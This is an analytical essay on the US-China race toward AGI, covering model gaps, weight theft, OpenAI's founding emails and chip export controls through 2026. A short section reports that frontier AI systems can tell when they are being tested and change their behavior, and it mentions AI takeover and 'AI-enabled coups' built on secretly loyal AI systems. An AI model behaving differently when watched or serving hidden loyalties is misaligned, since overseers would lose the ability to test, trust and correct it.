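American leaders also held back for reasons unrelated to the number of bombs. The political scientist George Quester wrote a book about why the United States did not use threats or preventive war to keep its monopoly. Blackwell writes in his review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, that Quester left no hypothesis unexamined. One possible reason is that the Americans thought they had more time. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, predictions of when other countries would get the bomb were crucial to American policy, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A country with a lead in AI would also have to guess how long it would last.

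AI might remove some of these obstacles. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a superintelligence could bring about regime change without bloodshed, which a government might be much more willing to attempt than a nuclear attack. Bostrom writes that an AI acting on its own goals might not share human caution. A state will normally refuse to risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold, but an AI might take that gamble.

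The bomb was also a single weapon, while AI could improve nearly all weapons. These are good reasons to think an AI monopoly would give a greater advantage than the atomic one did. The advantage would have to be much greater to bring lasting dominance, since the leader in Bostrom's example is only six months ahead, and four years were not enough for the United States to stop the Soviet Union, whose economy the war had devastated, from building its own bomb.

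### Copying, theft and the gap with China

The leader can secure lasting dominance only before its rival catches up. Across six Cold War military and space technologies, Bostrom found that the nearest follower was between one month behind (putting a person into space) and five years behind (missiles with several independently aimed warheads).

Every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI also believes the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI may have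 a political agenda. In testimony to the House committee on China, Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more".

Caixin Global reports a Stanford figure that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. This is compatible with a seven-month lag, because two models can get similar scores on a test even if one needed seven more months of research. If capability doubled every four months, that lag would mean a 3.4-fold difference. Nobody knows which of these measures best predicts military or economic power.

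The gap also changes with each release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, and the blog post appeared a day after the announcement, so this is only a first impression.

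All these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. A company might keep its best model for its own research during an intelligence explosion, and the real gap could then be much larger than the public one. A seven-month lag is also long enough to matter under runaway growth. By the same calculation as before, the leader would be 8 times as capable as its rival with a month to go and 71 times as capable with three days to go.

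For now, followers seem to stay close to the leaders by copying them. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download and run. Since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower" and let the Americans do the pioneering. That is a sensible and inexpensive strategy unless a lead becomes decisive, in which case it would be disastrous.

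Theft could close the gap much faster than imitation. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If the leading model can do AI research itself, a spy who steals its weights also gains that ability. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth as many chips as the leader, could run only about a tenth as many copies.

Bostrom gave some reasons to expect fewer of the leader's ideas to leak to rivals. A follower who falls too far behind may be unable to understand the leader's latest ideas. The leader might also tighten its security, and an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. His point about understanding applies much less to model weights, because a thief can run a model without knowing how it works. Protecting the weights would therefore depend on security, which would have to hold against a major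 government for as long as the leader wanted to stay ahead.

### An advantage that nobody controls

Dominance also depends on Good's condition that the machine be docile, because a country cannot use an AI that it doesn't control. Mateusz points out that an AI could be capable of taking over or badly disrupting civilization but unable to reliably shift the balance of power in favor of the country that built it.

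The speed that makes a lead decisive also makes the AI harder to control. In Bostrom's example, only three months separate the crossover from strong superintelligence, and the rival catches up six months after that. If the leader spent four of those six months testing whether its AI was safe to rely on, it would have two months left to use it. Rendall and colleagues report that current frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior, so even four months of tests might not show whether the AI was safe. A slower takeoff would allow more testing but would also shrink the leader's advantage.

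This objection is much weaker if researchers find a reliable method of control before any explosion begins. The leader could then use its AI almost at once, and whether it gained dominance would depend on the other obstacles. At present, a government that values a decisive advantage has to discount that advantage by the chance that the AI would not obey.

Even if AI obeyed orders, whoever gave them could abuse that power. Fearon remarks that if AI really had godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. He cites a study of "AI-enabled coups", in which a president, a general or the head of an AI company builds a workforce of AI systems secretly loyal to one person. If that happened in the United States, American democracy would be defeated even though an American had won the race.

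## How the idea reached AI companies and US officials before 2023

When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, they believed they were racing Google to build AGI. American officials who worried about China were thinking about trade, weapons and technology in general, and their case didn't depend on AGI. These two concerns had separate origins but began to merge in 2017. By October 2022, when the United States restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips, some people in Washington held both.

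### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute ran for people interested in the ideas of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. He argued that AI researchers should copy the way the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed the name of his new company, DeepMind, which he had not mentioned publicly before. According to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who funded the conference.

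Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Business Insider, citing a New York Times report, writes that Thiel agreed to meet him and his cofounders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Thiel then invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who also funds work on the risks of AI, invested later. A commenter on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently Tallinn, says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

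The futurists' conference therefore gave DeepMind access to its first large investor. It is harder to show that the futurists' ideas also shaped the company, since Hassabis won Thiel's attention with chess and has never explained why he wanted Thiel's money in particular. But he still uses their vocabulary. At an event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said people would one day realize they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity".

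### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended the book on Twitter and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, credits Bostrom with giving respectability to ideas that had mostly appeared in science fiction and on obscure blogs.

In 2015 Musk argued about AI with Google cofounder Larry Page. Musk told a California jury in 2026 that Page had predicted a utopia and called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors people over digital forms of life. He said that OpenAI existed because of that remark, Fortune (2026) reports. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he had good reason to present its founding as a moral cause. But emails from the period, most of which came out through the same lawsuit, show that he and Altman wanted to beat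 Google.

On May 25, 2015, Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether people could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI." The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

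The message contains nearly the whole argument that someone else will build AGI first, with a company as the rival. But the Manhattan Project Altman proposed had little in common with the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. He wanted to recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers, have a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world, and support regulation. His comparison referred to gathering talent in one place and involved no government, weapon or foreign enemy.

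The founders also hoped to avoid a contest for dominance. Altman described the safest future as a "distributed" one, in which AI gave power to individuals. Greg Brockman, another cofounder, wanted people to talk about humanity winning, rather than any one group or company. But in February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

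The idea of an intelligence explosion also gave OpenAI, which was founded on openness, a reason to become more secretive later. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that sharing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, considered what would happen in a "hard takeoff", a very sudden intelligence explosion. He reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, and Musk agreed.

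OpenAI's leaders also took seriously the idea that the first AGI could give its owner lasting dominance. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes a September 2017 message in which Brockman and Sutskever said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but told Musk that the company structure under discussion could also make him a dictator by giving him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

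### The alarm over China

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Lis Siegel, who studies US-China relations at Oxford, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that American media treated the plan as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. A trade dispute had already worsened relations, and few Americans knew much about both AI and China. She thinks these conditions made a rivalry over AI possible, though not inevitable.

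Companies soon used the rivalry to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He said Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that strict American rules on uses such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind competitors with different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this testimony as an early case of a company using China to fend off oversight.

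Zuckerberg's argument does not depend on AGI. Companies sell facial recognition and governments use it, so a country that restricts it may lose some of the market. The claim may be exaggerated, but someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible could still believe it.

The alarm reached the Pentagon largely through Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was already advising the Defense Department. Siegel recounts that Schmidt had doubted China's prospects, but in late 2017 began to warn forcefully that it was beating the United States at AI. Schmidt suggested a national commission on AI, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote a letter in support, and Schmidt became the commission's chairman. Siegel does not think Schmidt created the race story alone, since many people were making similar claims. But Schmidt could take it from industry into government because he had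 a position in both.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked from 2019 to 2021. Its final report warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, the report called for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Each of these measures could make sense in a long technological competition with no end point.

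The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31 percent a year. That growth is fast enough to meet Wallace's test for an arms race, but his test applies to whole military budgets, and AI was a very small part of the Pentagon's.

### How often the news described a race

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, measured how common this way of talking had become. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, such as "arms race", "battle for talent" or "two-man contest". They then sorted the uses by whether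 the purpose was to urge a change, explain the state of the world, or criticize the frame itself.

Their provisional findings were:

- The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015.
- Most articles used the frame to explain, though a growing share used it to urge change or criticized it.
- Both urging and criticism were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters.
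- The Americans who most often used it to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.
- Outside the United States, such uses came most often from the French and Russian governments.

Talk of competition peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, two years before China's plan appeared, which complicates the claim that the plan started the race idea. Journalists wrote about competition more often in 2019 than in 2015, but its share fell because AI coverage as a whole grew faster. China's plan may have changed which rival journalists described more than how often they described one.

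The study can't test that directly, because its definition combines contests between companies with contests between countries. An article about Google and Facebook competing for engineers would count the same as one about Chinese missiles. The measure also doesn't separate AGI from AI in general. The three publications are read largely by professionals, so they are better evidence of what officials and executives were reading than of what the public thought.

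### Where the two concerns met

In 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that superintelligence could threaten human survival. Siegel regards this as the first time Musk raised the subject explicitly before a large political audience. The warning did not depend on rivalry with China.

That same summer, OpenAI's leaders began to connect AGI with China. On July 21, a day after China published its plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about it. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that he agreed completely and proposed a path in three stages. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and in 2018 become a for-profit company doing research and hardware. The third stage was "Government project (when: ??)".

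The emails were written that day and are court exhibits, so this is the best-documented case of the two concerns coming together. But they show less than they might seem to, because Musk feared that China would take OpenAI's work, implying that he thought OpenAI was ahead, and because the news only added to the reasons for a change the founders were already discussing. In messages from July 13, also in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and said that he and Sutskever agreed.

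The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sam Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that the claim was just a "sales pitch".

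If the report is accurate, Altman made the essential case for a national AGI project seven years before the Commission did. He described a rival government competing for a single prize and asked for public money. He had used the name "Manhattan Project" for his own plan in 2015, and now he applied it to China.

The evidence for this episode is much weaker than for Musk's email. It comes from a magazine's account of private conversations nine years earlier. The article's two writers discuss it in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz 2026). Altman did have a motive to exaggerate. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company realized in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing, and in July Sutskever estimated that the hardware would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. But a motive doesn't prove that Altman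 knew the claim was false, and he may have believed a rumor that happened to help him.

### From risk research to government

Researchers who studied catastrophic risks from AI also brought the idea to Washington. Jason Matheny had researched threats to human survival at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. He later ran the agency that funds research for US intelligence, worked at CSET and for Schmidt's commission, and joined the White House science office. O'Sullivan quotes him as saying that effective altruists, who try to do the most good by careful calculation, could "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

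Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to White House technology jobs. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, attributes the key work on the 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Chhabra and Buchanan. CSET received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer has no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection.

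These job histories are good evidence of who was involved, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Of the three men, Transformer describes only Matheny as having studied threats to human survival, and a person could work at CSET without expecting AGI soon. The researchers who counted race language in the news also worked at CSET, and they warned that seeing AI as an arms race could lead governments to neglect safety.

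Many of the people who worried most about AI had opposed a race. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, said in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". But people who think a dangerous technology cannot be stopped may see its danger as a reason to build it before a less careful rival does. Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015. Siegel observes that advocates of racing now apply the same reasoning to China, and add that the government should interfere as little as possible.

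### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also covered some goods made outside the United States. They involved Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment and had not wanted to take part. This was the first major American policy aimed at slowing the development of advanced AI in China.

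The technology analyst Paul Triolo explains the policy in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In his account it combined two ideas:

- **Compute governance.** People concerned with AI safety had noticed that advanced AI needs large amounts of specialized hardware. Unlike an idea, a chip is something a government can count and refuse to sell. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had already identified compute as a key factor.
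- **Choke points.** American policymakers had begun to look for technologies that China needed and could get only from the United States and its allies. Advanced chips were an obvious candidate.

Triolo argues that compute governance began as a way to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and that its supporters came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022, fearing what it might do with an early lead in AGI. He says former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In a speech in autumn 2022, Sullivan called advanced computing important to national security.

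Officials gave military reasons for the controls. According to Triolo, they cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and its armed forces, and the risk that China would use the chips in supercomputers that model weapons. Triolo thinks that they misunderstood military-civil fusion and that weapons modeling had little to do with the work of leading Chinese AI companies, which were civilian firms with few or no military links. This is a reasonable objection to the controls but weak evidence that the officials were insincere. An army could later use chips that a civilian company bought, and governments do use supercomputers to design and maintain nuclear weapons.

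The military explanation is the better documented of the two, though this account of it comes from a critic of the policy. The rule's formal title mentions advanced computing, semiconductors and supercomputers, but not AI or AGI. Sullivan's list of important technologies included quantum computing and microelectronics as well as AI. Both the title and the list fit a general effort to stay ahead of China.

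The evidence that AGI was also a motive is mostly indirect. Transformer writes that the administration's restrictions were partly driven by a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. But it also says key officials grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. It quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", but they were describing conversations about Biden's whole term. Officials may have given a reason in 2025 that had mattered much less to them in 2022.

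Some of the people who worked on the controls probably had AGI in mind, given their backgrounds. Officials who worried about weapons instead could support the same rule without settling whether AGI was coming, because they too wanted China to have fewer advanced chips.

Triolo also says that when Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, he was writing about open and closed AI development, not a contest between great powers. This is only partly right, since Bostrom's 2014 book also considered what governments would do, and Shulman and Armstrong had written about a race between states about four years earlier. US officials narrowed the idea from governments in general to China.

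### Lindsay's objection: AGI as an end-times belief

Critics have asked why so many people accepted the idea. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) offers an explanation by comparing talk of AGI to a religious prophecy of the end of the world. In this story, a godlike machine will arrive on a predicted date, the faithful will upload their minds and live forever, and everyone else will face catastrophe. The call for an international ban on AGI is also part of the story, as the force that holds back the end. Lindsay notes that Thiel, whose money helped launch DeepMind, now uses openly religious language and warns that fear of AI could lead to a tyranny of regulators, which Thiel calls the antichrist.

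Lindsay also complains that people spread the prophecy because they benefit from it. AI companies can use it to raise money and to ask for safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Defense contractors can use it to sell weapons by warning that China will otherwise get superintelligence first. Lindsay calls this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech meant to persuade without concern for truth.

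The private emails count against this second complaint, at least for OpenAI's founders, who seem to have meant what they said. Altman was not selling anything to the public when he wrote to Musk in May 2015, and Musk was committing his own money when he complained of stress about DeepMind. Altman's reported claim about China is a better example of what Lindsay has in mind, because Altman made it while asking for money. Even a sincere belief can serve a company's interests, which is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting a company's account of a race.

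The sincerity of the emails doesn't refute the comparison with religion, since prophets are often sincere. But a resemblance to prophecy doesn't make a forecast false, and economists can at least try to test Good's argument by measurement. O'Sullivan, who is as suspicious of the AI companies as Lindsay is, compares the early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, but he accepts that it clarified questions of control and long-term risk and so helped later, more practical work on safety.

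Lindsay also finds contradictions in AGI talk, and points out that in logic anything follows from a contradiction. One of his examples is a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and others, which predicts that leaders will be unable to trust even their best intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. But these predictions are compatible, because an army could have very accurate missiles and still be deceived about where to aim them.

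Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", because he thinks computers cannot care about anything and so cannot exercise judgment. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area, but the case for racing requires only AI that is good at AI research. Someone could therefore agree with Lindsay about what computers lack and still worry about a country whose AI can design better AI.

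## The race to AGI in US policy since 2023

When US officials restricted China's supply of chips in October 2022, they did not have to decide whether AGI was coming. That question became harder to avoid after ChatGPT appeared the next month. The Biden and Trump administrations both then treated AI as a contest with China, but American officials have never agreed on what would count as winning. In 2024 an advisory commission said it was reaching AGI first. The Trump administration has mostly measured victory by how widely the world uses American technology, and by late 2026 it was using the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

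### The Biden administration after ChatGPT

According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. These ideas, together with the belief that China also wanted AGI, make up most of the case for racing.

In 2023 President Biden restricted American private investment in some Chinese technology companies. In January 2025, days before he left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Both measures make sense even for a country that only wants to stay ahead in AI for a long time.

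The Axios report that month on Biden's top officials also described a contest with China over AI. Transformer attributes the officials' fear to their beliefs about AGI. That is plausible given who was advising them, but the public measures don't establish it.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024, with a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top. MeriTalk describes two accompanying measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, at a pace and scale "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". The Pentagon would also give AI development a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings in American defense procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

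The US military controlled the original Manhattan Project. Under the Commission's plan, the government would instead pay private companies and give them priority for supplies. Neither measure determines who would control the AGI those companies built, which is an important question if AGI really would let its holder dominate the world.

The Commission also defines AGI inconsistently. Its definition covers systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equaled a capable person would meet only the first standard, so Congress would have trouble telling when the program had succeeded. Human-level AI is more likely to arrive soon, but AI that surpasses everyone at everything is more likely to be decisive in a war. A reader who treats the two as the same may conclude that a decisive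 weapon is close.

### What the Commission knew about China

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The 793-page report gives no evidence for this. It mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with the recommendation to build it.

The evidence it does give concerns technology in general. The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes Chinese programs to dominate future technologies, and lists quantum technology, biotechnology and battery storage alongside AI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgment that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. In February 2024 Helberg co-chaired the Commission's hearing on *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China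 Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), where a witness from CSET testified about investment in Chinese AI and the institutions behind its commercial development. This evidence supports the view that China is a serious competitor in AI, a much weaker claim than Helberg's.

The report also contains basic mistakes. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, but they have no bearing on what China is doing.

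The lack of evidence matters more, because the Commission's job is to study China and it had every reason to publish proof of a Chinese AGI project if it had any. China could still have a secret project, but that possibility alone doesn't justify spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In the late 1950s, American politicians and defense officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the United States built up its own missiles in response. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

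Helberg also argued from history, telling Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". That is true, as industrialization in the nineteenth century showed. But such a shift is much less than lasting dominance, and a country exploits a technology by using it, whether or not it invented it. His argument supports faster adoption of AI at least as well as it supports a crash program to invent AGI.

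A year later, the Commission applied similar reasoning to quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its claim that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, among other benefits. AI appears there only in parentheses. Quantum computing does have something like a finish line, since a powerful enough machine could break many of the codes now in use, but other countries can switch to new codes before anyone builds one. Nobody claims that quantum computers will redesign themselves and set off an intelligence explosion, so the Commission evidently did not need Good's loop to conclude that the leader would gain these benefits.

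USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes bringing the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions into a single body, because China keeps evading both.

### Two ways to win

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said the release showed that the race was very competitive. He argued that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". This is an ordinary argument against regulating any industry with foreign competitors, such as steel.

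Some of Trump's advisers rejected the idea of a race to AGI outright. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks measured success differently, saying America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A technology stack is all the products that AI needs, from chips to cloud services to models.

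Krishnan overstated his case. A disappointing year counts against a forecast for that year, but it can't show that AGI won't arrive in the next five years. The figures Anthropic published in 2026 on AI's growing share of AI research make his phrase "proven wrong" seem even harder to defend.

Sacks's measure is useful because analysts can count sales of chips and users of models, but it has no end point. A country with 80 percent of the world market this year can lose it over the next ten. Customers who have built their software around one company's chips find it expensive to switch, so an early lead in sales can last for some time. That gives a country the kind of lead any successful exporter might have, which falls short of a decisive strategic advantage.

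The two ideas of winning lead to different policies:

| Choice | If winning means building AGI first | If winning means the widest use of American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to China | Gives the rival what it needs most | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers |
| Publishing model weights | Gives followers the leader's work | Attracts users who might otherwise choose a Chinese model |
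| Using scarce computing power | For research and training | For serving customers at home and abroad |

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly followed Sacks's position. According to Transformer, the plan sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology. It called for measures that don't depend on reaching AGI before China: fewer regulations, faster construction of AI infrastructure, pressure on states not to write their own AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

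The administration's decisions on chip sales are better evidence of what it believed than its speeches are. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now classes both as military companies.

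The two chipmakers had delivered none of them by May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted its H200 shipments to China. But the approvals are hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. Sacks justified them by arguing that restrictions would push China to develop its own chips. That worry is sensible in a rivalry that lasts for decades, but if AGI were three years away and decisive, Chinese chips that became competitive in ten years would hardly matter.

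### "Super intelligence" becomes an official term

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration began to put "super intelligence" in the names of its AI initiatives. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. A Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary, so companies would face no legal penalty for breaking it. On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton has spoken of the risk of not being first.

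Clayton's remark suggests a race with a winner. The names are much weaker evidence of one, because the government has since used "super intelligence" to describe existing technology. In a November press release, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a rule on access to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" and called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" (BIS, 2026). The chips include Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and runs ordinary chatbots. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does not exist yet, so no country can already lead the world in it, and the press release makes sense only if "super intelligence" means AI.

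As a result, keyword searches can mislead people who study American policy. An official paper from 2024 that mentioned superintelligence was probably about machines far more capable than people, but one from November 2026 that uses the word may be about data centers in Malaysia.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them from data centers in third countries, which bought the chips legally and sold computing time over the internet. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the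 limit at roughly the power of 750 H100 chips and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other countries.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked data centers that share work. Training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication, so the rule should make it difficult for a Chinese company to train one abroad without a license. A company that only wants to run a finished model could perhaps rent 700 chips in each of many unconnected places. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which suggests that it is meant to stop AI development without interfering with online shopping.

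It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals Biden's Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new rule's effective date as November 19.

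The press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that this reflects a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule at all. It also notes that BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, since nothing is shipped to the customer, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A company could cite that history in a court challenge to the rule.

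The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. That purpose does not depend on the race having a finish line. But the administration had already approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to China and now wanted a say over the rental of 750, which shows that the government had not settled on one idea of winning.

### Congress after the midterms

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their margin at no less than 259 seats to 173 in the House, and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

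The result will probably change how Congress oversees AI companies more than how it views China. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip exports, and outside groups want hearings with technology executives and mandatory reports of AI incidents. But the two parties were already close on chips. At a hearing in June, members of both supported keeping America's lead in AI, according to Quaggin (2026), *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

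By December 1, lawmakers were trying to add chip limits to the annual defense bill, with support from the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China strengthened the push. A permanent ban goes further than Sacks's approach would allow. Like the 2022 controls, it could appeal both to people who expect AGI and to people who worry about ordinary weapons.

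Two reports from the same month describe a contest that does not center on AGI. The first, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), has technology chapters on China's use of data and its attempt to control the AI stack "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia counts 30 recommendations, ten marked as most important, and names AI, chips and data security as the main concerns. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission also found that China's army was seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI. It thought China was still well behind in computing power, mostly because of American export controls.

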